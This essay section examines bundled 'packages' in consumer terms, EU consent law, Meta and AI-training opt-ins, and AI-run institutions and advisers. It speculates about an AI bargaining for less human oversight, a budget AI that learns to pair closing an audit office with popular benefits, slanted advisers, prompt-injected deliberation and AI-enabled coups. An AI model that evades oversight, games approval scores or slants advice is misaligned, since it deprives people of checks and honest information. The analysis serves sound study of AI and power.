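People dislike many real terms when they see them. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused*, Soneji, Panda and colleagues (2025) showed people short descriptions of terms from a project that summarises companies' policies. Most participants said they understood the descriptions, and they judged about two-thirds of the terms to favour the company. But someone can think a term is unfair and still want the service, just as voter 2 in the first example accepts the loss of court review to get the rest of the package.

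*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes letting companies enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if they put them in a standard warning box. Like a plain summary of a bill, the box would mainly help people who would otherwise overlook the terms.

### The defence of standard terms

Defenders of standard terms have long known that few people read them. They argue that customers can be well served anyway.

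A company with millions of customers can't negotiate with each of them, and the money it saves by using standard terms may lead to lower prices. This is a good reason to have standard terms, but it doesn't favour any particular clause. The company would save just as much on negotiation if its terms let customers sue.

A more ambitious argument is that a minority of careful readers can protect everyone else. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that if enough buyers compare terms and avoid bad ones, a seller in a competitive market will improve its terms to keep those buyers. A seller that can't tell who reads the terms must offer the better ones to everyone. Courts have used similar reasoning. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 case about a software licence, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that competition among vendors, rather than judges rewriting contracts, protects consumers.

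Bakos and colleagues worked out how many people would have to read the terms for this to happen. Their example of a good term was technical support, which they estimated costs a seller about 20 percent of the price. Suppose 1,000 people are considering a $100 program. Non-readers all buy it, readers buy it only if it comes with support, and the seller has no other costs.

| Readers among 1,000 shoppers | Profit with support | Profit without support |
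|---|---|---|
| 2 | $80,000 | $99,800 |
| 100 | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| 200 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 300 | $80,000 | $70,000 |

The seller gains by offering support only if more than 200 shoppers read the licence, but only one or two do. AI systems that read terms for users might raise that number, but it would have to rise at least a hundredfold.

The number of careful readers needed to protect everyone depends on what the good term costs the seller. If it cost only five cents a copy, losing a single reader would be worse for the seller than providing it. Careful readers might protect everyone from a clause worth almost nothing to the company, but they are much less likely to stop the company from using data it values highly.

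Sellers can also often tell which customers read the terms. GitHub exempted its business customers from having their data used to train AI, and so did Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, when it changed its terms in 2025. Large organisations have lawyers who study contracts, so a company can keep its most careful customers by giving them separate terms, without improving the terms for anyone else. In its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, WSU responded by telling staff and students to use only university-managed Copilot licences for institutional code, unless they turned off training on a personal plan and got written approval. This protected the university's code but not the code of programmers elsewhere.

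Sellers do show some restraint in the terms they write. Bakos and colleagues cite a study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 software licences. Almost all were harsher than the legal rules that apply when a contract doesn't cover an issue, but not all were as harsh as the law allows. Companies may worry about their reputations, or may write strict terms and then relax them for customers who complain.

Complaints work best when they come from organised groups. In October 2026, Meta delayed new business terms on website crawling by three weeks after publishers objected (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*). Publishers had an obvious reason to read the terms because they depend on their websites for a living, but they won only a delay.

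The remaining defence is that people can leave. Easterbrook pointed out that a buyer who disliked the licence could return the software. This protects people who know about the term and can find a similar product without it. It protects them less when their friends all use the same social network or the alternatives have the same clause. Leaving may also come too late. When a user opts out, GitHub stops collecting their data for training, but the opt-out doesn't cover data it has already collected.

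People also may not use the rights they still have. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, ran four studies of customers deceived by a seller. Clauses that the customers had not read when they signed still had a significant negative effect on them when they discovered the deception.

### Europe's rule against bundled consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with this kind of package directly. Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether a person consented freely must take "utmost account" of whether a company made its service conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not need. Under Recital 43, which guides how the law is interpreted, such consent is presumed not to be free. The same is presumed if people cannot consent separately to different uses of their data where separate consent would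 be appropriate.

A map app, for example, needs a user's location to give directions, so it can require access to it. It does not need to share the user's movements with advertisers. If users must agree to that sharing to get directions, their consent is probably invalid.

The leading case began in 2019, when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, challenged the decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on it in July 2023 in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. The Court held that people can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data, but that the company's dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely. Users must be able to refuse particular kinds of unnecessary data processing without giving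 up the service. The company must offer those who refuse an equivalent service without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

In effect, the Court required a separate vote on the harmful part. But it also allowed a company to charge for a no.

### Meta's "pay or consent" offer

Meta relied on the Court's words about a fee when it introduced a subscription in November 2023. European users of Facebook and Instagram could either consent to the use of their personal data for advertising or pay a monthly fee, initially from €9.99, for a service without ads. Meta said the subscription followed the direction of Europe's highest court, according to Fortune (2024).

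There is a reasonable case for charging people who refuse tracking, since advertising pays for the free service and the company has to make up the lost revenue. But a fee can also work like a bad default. Someone who values privacy at €5 a month would refuse tracking if refusing were free, but will accept it to avoid paying €9.99, and the company can then cite that acceptance as consent.

A newer law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), sets a stricter test for the largest platforms. They must offer a less personalised but equivalent service to users who refuse to have their data combined. In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta had broken this rule. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the Commission fined Meta €200 million for not offering a version that relied on less personal data. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital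 Markets Act* explains that the decision covered only March to November 2024 because Meta then introduced a free option with less personalised ads.

The Commission was not satisfied with that option either. In June 2025 it warned Meta of possible daily fines, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. In December it announced that Meta would offer users an "effective choice" between fully personalised ads and ads based on less data from January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) said officials would then collect evidence on how the new version worked.

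BEUC examined the new screens in March 2026 and judged that most problems remained. Users still had to choose between paying and seeing ads before they reached the choice about data. Meta described the less personalised option in discouraging terms, and probably preselected full personalisation for most people, because it carried over their earlier settings. BEUC called on the Commission to impose further penalties where appropriate. The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on the January 2026 version.

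The case shows how much control an agenda setter has over the options even after a court orders it to separate a package. More than two years passed between the ruling and a version the Commission welcomed, and Meta designed every version in between.

### When Anthropic asked to train on users' chats

AI developers want to train on conversations with real users, and several have rewritten their terms to do so. On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would begin training its models on chats and coding sessions from users of its free and paid consumer plans who allowed it. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told users that taking part would help make the models safer and better at coding, analysis and reasoning.

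Existing users had until 8 October to accept the new terms and choose whether to allow training on their data. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. They could refuse training and keep the service, and could change the setting later. Those who allowed training also had to let Anthropic keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

*Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, from the AI news site The Decoder, describes the pop-up that existing users saw. It had a large black "Accept" button and a much smaller switch, already on, that allowed training. Anyone who pressed the button without noticing the switch agreed to training. The Decoder argued that this clearly failed Europe's standards for consent, under which a pre-ticked box does not count.

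The Decoder also reported that Anthropic would use the chats of anyone who did not opt out by the deadline. According to Anthropic's own text, however, users who did nothing had to make a selection before continuing. Anthropic therefore could not treat silence as permission to use their chats, though a hurried click was enough.

Training was not strictly part of a package, because users could refuse it and keep using Claude, but the design made the choice easy to overlook. Users already had a separate switch, so they needed it to be off by default, or to have two equally prominent buttons.

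Anthropic made few changes in response. It moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October, according to its log of policy changes. Meanwhile, training by default was becoming normal. OpenAI already did it with ChatGPT, and GitHub followed in April 2026, citing "established industry practices". AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, counted 39 posts in GitHub's discussion of the change and found one in favour, from a GitHub vice president. People who are content rarely post in such discussions, so the count is weak evidence of what users in general think.

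For users in Europe and the UK, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) lists AI development as a "legitimate interest" instead of relying on consent. This legal ground allows a company to process data without asking first, provided that people's rights do not outweigh its interests. People can object, but the rule against bundled consent does not apply because the company never asks for consent. In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could justify processing on Facebook's scale without consent, though it left the final assessment to the German court.

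American officials have also questioned whether clicking "accept" shows consent. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a statement on complaints against companies that advertised a service for listening to people through their devices. The companies said people had opted in by accepting the terms of their apps. According to the statement, clicking through mandatory terms is not "opt-in consent" to something so invasive.

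### What carries over to politics

Someone who refuses Facebook's terms can't use Facebook, but they keep the rights they would have given up, whatever everyone else decides. A voter who rejects a package is still bound by it if the majority accepts it, so being careful protects voters less than it protects users.

With AI training, people who refuse may even be better off than those who accept. GitHub expects its models to improve for all users, so those who opt out get better suggestions without contributing data. By contrast, a voter cannot keep court review and also collect the payment that came with its abolition.

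One user's acceptance can affect other people, though. A chat that one person lets a company keep may contain a friend's secrets. If most customers accept a clause, competitors may copy it, and people who dislike it may have no alternative. No single acceptance makes a company noticeably more powerful, so users have little reason to think about how much power millions of acceptances give it.

The studies of whether people read terms of service apply only partly to referendums. A single vote almost never decides a referendum, so voters have even less reason than shoppers to study a long document. But parties, journalists and campaigners read constitutional amendments and tell people what is in them, which hardly anyone does for software licences. Most Russians in Hale's survey knew that the 2020 package reset the count of Putin's presidential terms, while hardly any of NameDrop's users noticed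 the worst clauses in its terms of service.

Users of a private service can also turn to courts and regulators that the company does not control. The European Commission could order Meta to offer another option. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that in 2026 Meta lost an appeal that would have stopped millions of Facebook users from seeking damages for the use of their data. But a government that puts together a package may have power over the judges who would review it. Russia's 2020 amendments, for instance, let the president ask the upper house of parliament to dismiss Constitutional Court judges.

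## Would an AI-run institution compose harmful packages better than people do?

People composed all the packages described so far, often with only a rough idea of what voters wanted. The Russian government did not need advanced technology to learn that pensioners like higher pensions. An AI-run institution, meaning a public or private body in which AI systems draft, choose or carry out decisions, might work more systematically:

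1. An AI system estimates what each group of voters wants and what it objects to.
2. The system compares many combinations of measures and keeps those that look likely to pass.
3. It drafts the proposal and the case for it.
4. It tracks how people react, or predicts how they would, and revises the proposal.
5. It repeats all this faster than opponents can respond.

Comparing combinations and drafting text are the easiest steps. Thirty measures can be combined into more than a billion packages, too many for a committee to consider, but a computer program can sort through them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already write fluent legal text.

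Adjusting to reactions is harder. An institution could test its drafts on AI-generated people who answer questions as real voters might. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which develops such simulations, warns that people could misuse them to test manipulative messages at scale.

Speed would help most in a legislature, where a bill can go through many drafts in a week. A referendum campaign lasts for months and ends in a single vote, however fast the software is. None of these steps would help much if the system mispredicted what people want.

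### Three ways a harmful part could get in

In the simplest case, the people who control the AI want power and use the AI to find benefits popular enough to get the measures they need passed. 80,000 Hours describes something similar in a fictional scenario set in the 2030s. A council of officials and company executives oversees American AI development, and two companies' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and control what other members learn. With this influence, the executives don't need to take over by force, although they could.

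Leaders have always been able to ask aides for a package like this, but aides can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have stayed at least partly tied to people's interests because they depend on human officials, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. A leader who needs only an AI system to analyse opinion and draft the text does not face that restraint.

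An AI system might also have aims its developers did not intend. As long as it needed people's permission to act, it would have a reason to make giving permission attractive. A system that schedules hospital operations, for example, might offer shorter waiting times on condition that doctors stop reviewing its decisions. This is speculative, and there seems to be no recorded case of an AI system bargaining this way.

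Finally, a package could include a harmful part that nobody intended. Suppose a city scores its budget-drafting AI on residents' approval. The system tries closing the audit office and spending the savings on free bus travel. The free travel raises approval by 3 points, and the loss of the audit office lowers it by only 1, because few residents know what the office does. The system therefore learns to pair the two. Approval may rise further in later years, because no auditors are left to report wasted money. The same scoring could lead the system to close other offices that provide similar checks.

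Kulveit and colleagues also think that people could lose influence without any "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". But they mainly worry about competition that pushes companies and states to replace people with AI, not about systems that learn from approval ratings.

The package may look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Replacing the mayor would help if the mayor wanted to escape the auditors, but not if the city kept scoring the system by approval alone.

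### Where packages fit in research on AI and power

80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme power concentration. People could use AI to seize control of institutions, become so rich that institutions no longer constrain them, or interfere with other people's ability to understand events and organise. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, focuses on the first route, especially on AI systems loyal to one leader. Stead and Hobbs split their definition into three parts: AI helps a person or group gain power, they use it to disempower a majority, and the result becomes entrenched.

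None of these works presents packages as a route to power, so the connection is an inference. A package could plausibly help entrench power if voters approved removing a check in return for a benefit. 80,000 Hours comes close when it suggests that AI could make personalised offers to each member of Congress, including money and help with re-election. But an offer to one legislator is a bribe or a vote trade, and other people can't vote on it.

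Kulveit and colleagues describe a closer case, which they call relative disempowerment. A state that hands administration, policing and justice to AI systems might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, while its citizens lose the ability to influence it. Politicians would still vote, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. The gains and losses arrive together, as in a package, but nobody puts the whole exchange to a vote. It happens through many separate decisions, more like the small steps by which elected leaders have weakened democracies.

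Their argument also implies that the popular part of some packages, such as a cash payment, could shift power to the government on its own. If AI replaces most workers, a government might tax AI companies and use the money to support everyone else. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

### How well AI predicts individual opinions

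Jones and colleagues say that their agenda setter "must have total information" about voters' opinions to manipulate a group successfully, and needs to work out new packages for each group.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, updated November 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether AI could supply this information. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for two hours, and the participants also completed surveys and experiments. Language models then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

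| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reported an earlier result from this project as "85% as accurate" as people's own answers two weeks later. On that scale, the best result in the table is about 95 percent (75.2 divided by 79.5). That is impressive as a simulation, but an agenda setter needs to know how people will vote, so the relevant figure is 75.2.

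The earlier package of three unpopular measures passes 3–2 if the setter is right about all five voters. If the setter's information about each opinion is 75 percent likely to be right, the package passes only about 42 percent of the time. The figure is below half because nine of the fifteen opinions are negative. Even at 79.5 percent, which matches people's own consistency, the package would pass about 43 percent of the time.

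This probably understates what AI could do. Many survey questions have more than two answers, so predicting whether someone likes or dislikes a measure should be easier. A setter could also choose packages with a bigger margin for error. Legislators are also likely to be more predictable than the public because they have voting records and party loyalties.

However, interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of what participants did in economic games with real money. That is a problem for a system that must estimate how large a payment would change someone's vote.

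Few institutions have a two-hour interview with every voter, and predictions from basic facts about people are much less accurate than predictions from such interviews. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used 20 choices between policy proposals from each of 1,991 Chileans. Nine language models that anyone can download matched the person's choice 51 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. On a subset of the same choices, predicting that everyone would pick the more popular proposal was right 68 percent of the time. In Chile, France and Brazil, swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12 to 31 percent of the models' choices.

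Commercial models have similar problems. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three of them six facts about each of 340 Americans and asked them to predict each person's views on vaccines. A standard statistical model given the same facts agreed better with the real answers in four of six comparisons. Only 4 percent of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34 percent and GPT-5.4-mini predicted none. All three language models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, with average errors on vaccine safety 1.4 to 2.7 times as large.

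Models stronger than those in these two studies now exist, but an institution that relied on such predictions would still misjudge some groups more than others, and could offer those groups benefits they don't want.

### How well AI predicts groups

Mistakes about individuals matter less in a large electorate, because many of them cancel out. Suppose a million people are divided equally among the opinions of the five voters. The setter then expects the package to get 60 percent of the vote, and can overestimate its support by nearly 10 points and still win.

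*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well sixteen language models predict group opinion. It expressed each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. A model worth r respondents has a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / r) on a question that splits people 60 to 40. The table applies this formula to some of the paper's results, all from polls conducted after the models' training ended.

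| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model, whole population | 7 | 19 points |
| Strongest model, whole population | 49 | 7 points |
| Strongest model, one subgroup | 27 | 9 points |
| Strongest model, one subgroup, given the overall poll result | 163 | 4 points |
| Same question in a poll about two weeks earlier | 286 | 3 points |

A language model alone is a poor substitute for a poll. A government that wants to know whether people like a pension increase should ask a thousand of them, which gives a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points.

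A model is more useful when combined with real polling, especially for estimating the views of subgroups such as young voters or supporters of one party. Given the overall result and responses from 25 real members of each group, the strongest model's estimate was worth 186 respondents, compared with at most 46 for statistical methods without a language model. Whoever composes a package needs to know which benefit would win over which group, so this is where AI could help most. AI would help a government or company with good polling data much more than an outsider without any.

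These averages hide some large mistakes. Bang and colleagues found that a tenth of the questions caused half of the strongest model's squared error. The models were also much less useful in surveys of people underrepresented online, such as those in Africa and Latin America. Asking a second model provides little check, because when the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

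*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports worse results. In that study, GPT-6-sol played individual citizens with different ages, educations and home regions. On four environmental questions, its results for groups were off by about 24 points on average, and it got the direction of differences between groups wrong more often than right. Bang and colleagues instead asked models directly for percentages, and used different questions and populations, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the gap between the two studies' results.

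Searching through more packages makes it more likely that support for the best-looking one is overestimated. Suppose 1,000 packages would each win 45 percent of the vote, and the prediction for each has a typical error of 7 points. If the errors are independent, the package that looks best will appear to have about 68 percent support but would still lose with 45 percent. Similar packages would share some of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. The setter could also avoid most of the problem by using AI to draw up a shortlist and then polling real people about those packages.

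### Which opinions go together

Knowing how many people support each measure is not enough to predict the vote on a package. If the same two voters supported all three unpopular measures in the earlier example and everyone else opposed them, the package would fail 3–2 instead of passing, even though polls on the separate measures would be identical.

A setter therefore needs to know which opinions the same people tend to hold. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether language models can reproduce these combinations, using 100 questions from each of two American surveys, one of them about elections. They had six models generate complete sets of answers, then measured how far each real person's answers were from the closest generated set. A score of 1 means the generated sets are as close to the real ones as those from another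 sample of real people would be, and higher scores are worse.

| How the answers were generated | Values survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from real results | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers are related | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The language models did worse than a method that ignores connections between answers. Stronger models and more reasoning sometimes closed that gap, but no version matched the statistical model of pairs of answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, since both simple methods used real answers from the people being simulated. But a government with its own survey could use those methods without a language model.

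Fuentes-Jofre and Candia found a related weakness when they mapped real and simulated people by their policy choices. In their main comparisons, the simulated people had at most about a tenth of the variation of the real ones. A simulation in which people think too much alike would hide the differences that a package of unpopular measures depends on.

### AI in lawmaking today

Some governments already use AI to draft or choose public decisions. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a new office that would use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest changes. Officials expected it to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. Two months later the government announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The country's rulers don't need voters to approve their laws, so they have little need for a package that would win a referendum.

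Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025 and said it would keep corruption out of public contracts. Choosing between bids for a contract is a much narrower power than deciding what parliament votes on. Rama remained legally responsible for the system.

A smaller case from Brazil is more relevant to how closely legislators scrutinize what they pass. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The law seems to have been harmless, but his colleagues didn't know an AI had drafted it when they voted.

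In *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier discuss a more worrying use of AI: writing "microlegislation", small provisions that serve a narrow interest and that few people notice. Lobbyists already write these by hand. Sanders and Schneier argue that AI could help them find small changes to a law that would have large effects, and then draft the wording.

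Hiding harmful provisions in long bills would make packages more dangerous in a different way from predicting opinion better. A provision that nobody notices doesn't need a popular part to compensate for it. West Virginia's English-language rider shows that provisions can go unnoticed even without AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems come to write and interpret most laws, people may need an AI system's help to understand the law.

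### Why AI might add little

Sceptics can point out that rulers already get the information they need from ordinary polls, which showed how popular Russia's pension and wage clauses were. When Bang and colleagues had a recent poll on the same question, adding a language model's unaided prediction improved the estimate by at most 1 percent. Subgroups are the main exception, and many governments can afford to poll those too.

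Controlling the agenda also matters more than computing power. Putin controlled both the contents of the 2020 package and the voting procedure, so he needed only a rough idea of public opinion. Someone who could predict public opinion perfectly but had no right to propose a package could not have put one to a vote.

Better predictions could still decide a close vote. Hugo Chávez might have won his 2007 referendum if he had known which changes were losing him the most votes. He won approval for unlimited re-election in 2009 anyway, with a narrower proposal, after learning from the defeat what an AI system might have predicted beforehand.

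The sceptics' strongest point may be that people who can seize power don't need votes. 80,000 Hours describes how someone who controlled enough military AI systems could stage a coup with little human help. That person would have no reason to offer pensions in exchange for weaker courts. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte did ask for voters' approval after his coup in 1851, but he depended on soldiers and officials who might have turned against him. If AI systems replaced those people, a future leader might not seek voters' approval.

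This suggests that packages matter most while leaders still need consent, and that they could matter less as AI becomes more powerful. They would also help people who have legal authority but no army, such as the head of a company or a regulator.

Opponents may have good AI too. 80,000 Hours notes that competition between developers could give many people access to capable systems, and that voters, the media and civil society will try hard to keep the power they have. An opposition party could use the same predictions to find the measure in a package that its supporters dislike most, and campaign on it.

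However, the sceptics assume that the benefits on offer stay about the same. In the fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032. Whoever controlled that money could offer far larger payments than any government can today, which could win over people like voter 4 in the first five-voter example. AI could therefore make harmful packages more successful by paying for better benefits, even if it predicted opinions no better than pollsters do.

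### Packages that leave everyone better off

The same search could find packages that serve everyone. Suppose there are three projects, each worth +5 to a different voter and −2 to each of the other two.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +3 | +3 | −4 | +2 | Passes 2–1 |
| A, B and C | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | Passes 3–0 |

An agenda setter who cares only about voters 1 and 2 will propose A and B, while one who wants nobody to lose will propose all three. Anyone can see this with three projects. With thirty measures and a hundred groups, people might never find the package that leaves everyone better off, but an AI system might find it.

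Google DeepMind has already built a similar system for written statements. Its Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, collects people's opinions on a political question, drafts several group statements and predicts how each person would rank them. It then revises the winner in response to criticism. UK participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The process has much in common with the five steps at the start of this section, but its designers meant it to help people reach agreement rather than gain power.

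AI could also reduce the need for packages. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) points out that political parties offer voters bundles of policies partly because nobody has time to judge every proposal. He proposes giving each citizen a personal AI system that learns their views and helps them express a preference on each policy separately.

He tested the idea with choices that 267 Brazilians made between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 election. The best of six language models, all now several years old, correctly predicted 76.7 percent of the choices made by people who were not in its training data. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models predicted choices better than a simple rule that everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. Unlike the models in Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's study, these were trained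 on real choices, which probably explains much of their better performance.

The predictions were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a university education than for graduates. If such systems voted on people's behalf, they would represent those groups less accurately. Gudiño-Rosero also studied how participants in an AI-run discussion could steer the result by planting instructions in their contributions, so a system built to find agreement could instead serve whoever is best at manipulating it.

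Jones and colleagues suggest that once a group has collected everyone's opinion of every measure, it can simply count the votes on each one and doesn't need an agenda setter to combine them. This would not work well for measures that depend on each other. For most others, an institution that knows enough to compose a harmful package could use the same information to decide each measure separately.

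## Would AI advisers expose the harmful part or hide it?

Many people deciding whether to accept a package may ask an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that explains people's options or recommends one. The adviser could point out a harmful part that few people would have found themselves. It could also describe the package accurately and still leave them unaware of what they would lose.

Take an invented package with two articles. One pays every adult $200 a month. The other closes the national audit office, an independent body that checks how the government spends public money, and gives its work to the finance ministry. An adviser might summarise the package in either of these ways:

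> Summary A: Every adult would receive $200 a month, starting in January. The money would arrive automatically, with no forms to fill in. The proposal would also bring the review of public spending into the finance ministry, which would save $40 million a year. If the proposal fails, there will be no payment.

> Summary B: The proposal would end independent audits of the government. It would close the national audit office and have the finance ministry check public spending, including its own. It would also pay every adult $200 a month, starting in January. If the proposal fails, there will be no payment and the audits will continue.

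Even if every sentence in both summaries is true, someone who reads only summary A won't learn that independent audits would end. Summary A mentions the finance ministry's new job but not the closure of the audit office. It also emphasises the payment and presents the change to audits only as a saving.

The order of information in a summary can matter even when the summary leaves nothing out. If summary B began with the payment, a reader who stopped after one sentence would learn only about the payment. An adviser can also add a recommendation, such as "You said money is tight, so a yes vote would probably suit you." A reader of summary B could weigh that advice against the loss of the audits, but summary A doesn't mention that loss.

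Sometimes an AI adviser omits the harmful part because the user's question doesn't cover it. Someone who asks "How much would I get?" can receive a correct and complete answer that doesn't mention the audit office.

### Why advisers might help or harm

The hopeful view is that AI advisers would expose harmful provisions in documents that people barely read. An AI system can read every article of a new constitution, look up the laws it repeals and explain what would change for a particular person, which until now mostly required a lawyer. If advisers were loyal to their users, burying a harmful provision in a long document would no longer work well.

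AI advisers might be most useful to the people who know least. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, point out that voting advice applications, which use a questionnaire to match people with parties, mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. Chatbots reach a much wider public, and people can ask them questions in their own words.

One worry is that millions of people may come to rely on a few AI advisers. About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. A few companies make the most popular chatbots, and each company can change what its chatbot tells all its users at once. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus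 treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

That episode was easy to notice, but a company with a stake in a package could slant its AI's advice more subtly. It might want to end audits of its own government contracts, or a sponsor might pay it to present a proposal favourably. The same conflict of interest arises whenever someone asks a chatbot whether to accept its maker's new terms of service. An AI system with aims its developers did not intend might also favour packages that reduce human oversight of AI, though this is speculative.

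Both views could be right about the same adviser. It might give users good reason to trust it by advising them honestly on a thousand phone contracts, then give them slanted advice on the one proposal that affects its maker.

### What AI summaries leave out

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested how accurately five language models represented each speaker when summarising European Parliament debates. The models systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented people who spoke languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties more faithfully. The gap between parties came mainly from omissions rather than false statements about what speakers had said.

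These findings are about debates, but an adviser with the same weakness could skip an important clause in the middle of a long package. Instructing the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not help. Having them summarise each speech separately and then combine the results significantly reduced the bias against speeches in the middle, though the gaps between parties and languages remained. An adviser could likewise summarise every article of a package before deciding which ones to mention.

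Omissions also occur in summaries of legal texts. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, lists them as one of three dominant kinds of failure. In one case, a small language model approved a summary that correctly said a mortgage contract was void because one party had lacked the capacity to make decisions. The summary left out the evidence for that finding and the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court. *TriBench-Ko* calls this kind of failure "directionally correct, materially incomplete".

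An adviser may also repeat the flattering language of the document it explains. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) examined 368 AI answers to questions about privacy policies and found that only 12, about 3 percent, echoed a policy's euphemistic, marketing-like wording and added uncritical reassurance. But a government that writes a package also chooses its wording, and it could call the closure of its audit office "modernising financial review" in the hope that advisers would repeat the phrase.

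AI summaries can also make an offer look less appealing. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models, all now old, changed the framing of about 15 percent of the texts they summarised, for instance from positive to neutral. When summarising product reviews, they tended to play down the praise.

Developers could try to catch omissions by having another AI system check each summary. But *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. A checker that goes through summary A sentence by sentence will find no mistakes.

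Some checkers even have instructions to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines AI systems that check AI-written notes of medical consultations. One such system, already in regular use, had instructions that information missing from a note was not an error and that it must not flag it. A developer who tested advisers under similar instructions would give summary A full marks.

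Human users may not catch the problem either. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) studied AI advice on Romanian laws and concluded that details the AI invents are most likely to do damage when the legislator has no time to verify them and whoever checks them doesn't know the subject. Voters usually have even less time than legislators to check such advice.

### How accurate voting advice has been

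Before the November 2026 US midterms, researchers from the Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the results, which the broadcaster NPR first reported. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

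Forum AI got a worse result in an earlier test, finding at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An adviser might do better with a package if it had the full text, because it would rely less on old information. It would still have to work out what the text meant, which is harder than finding a deadline.

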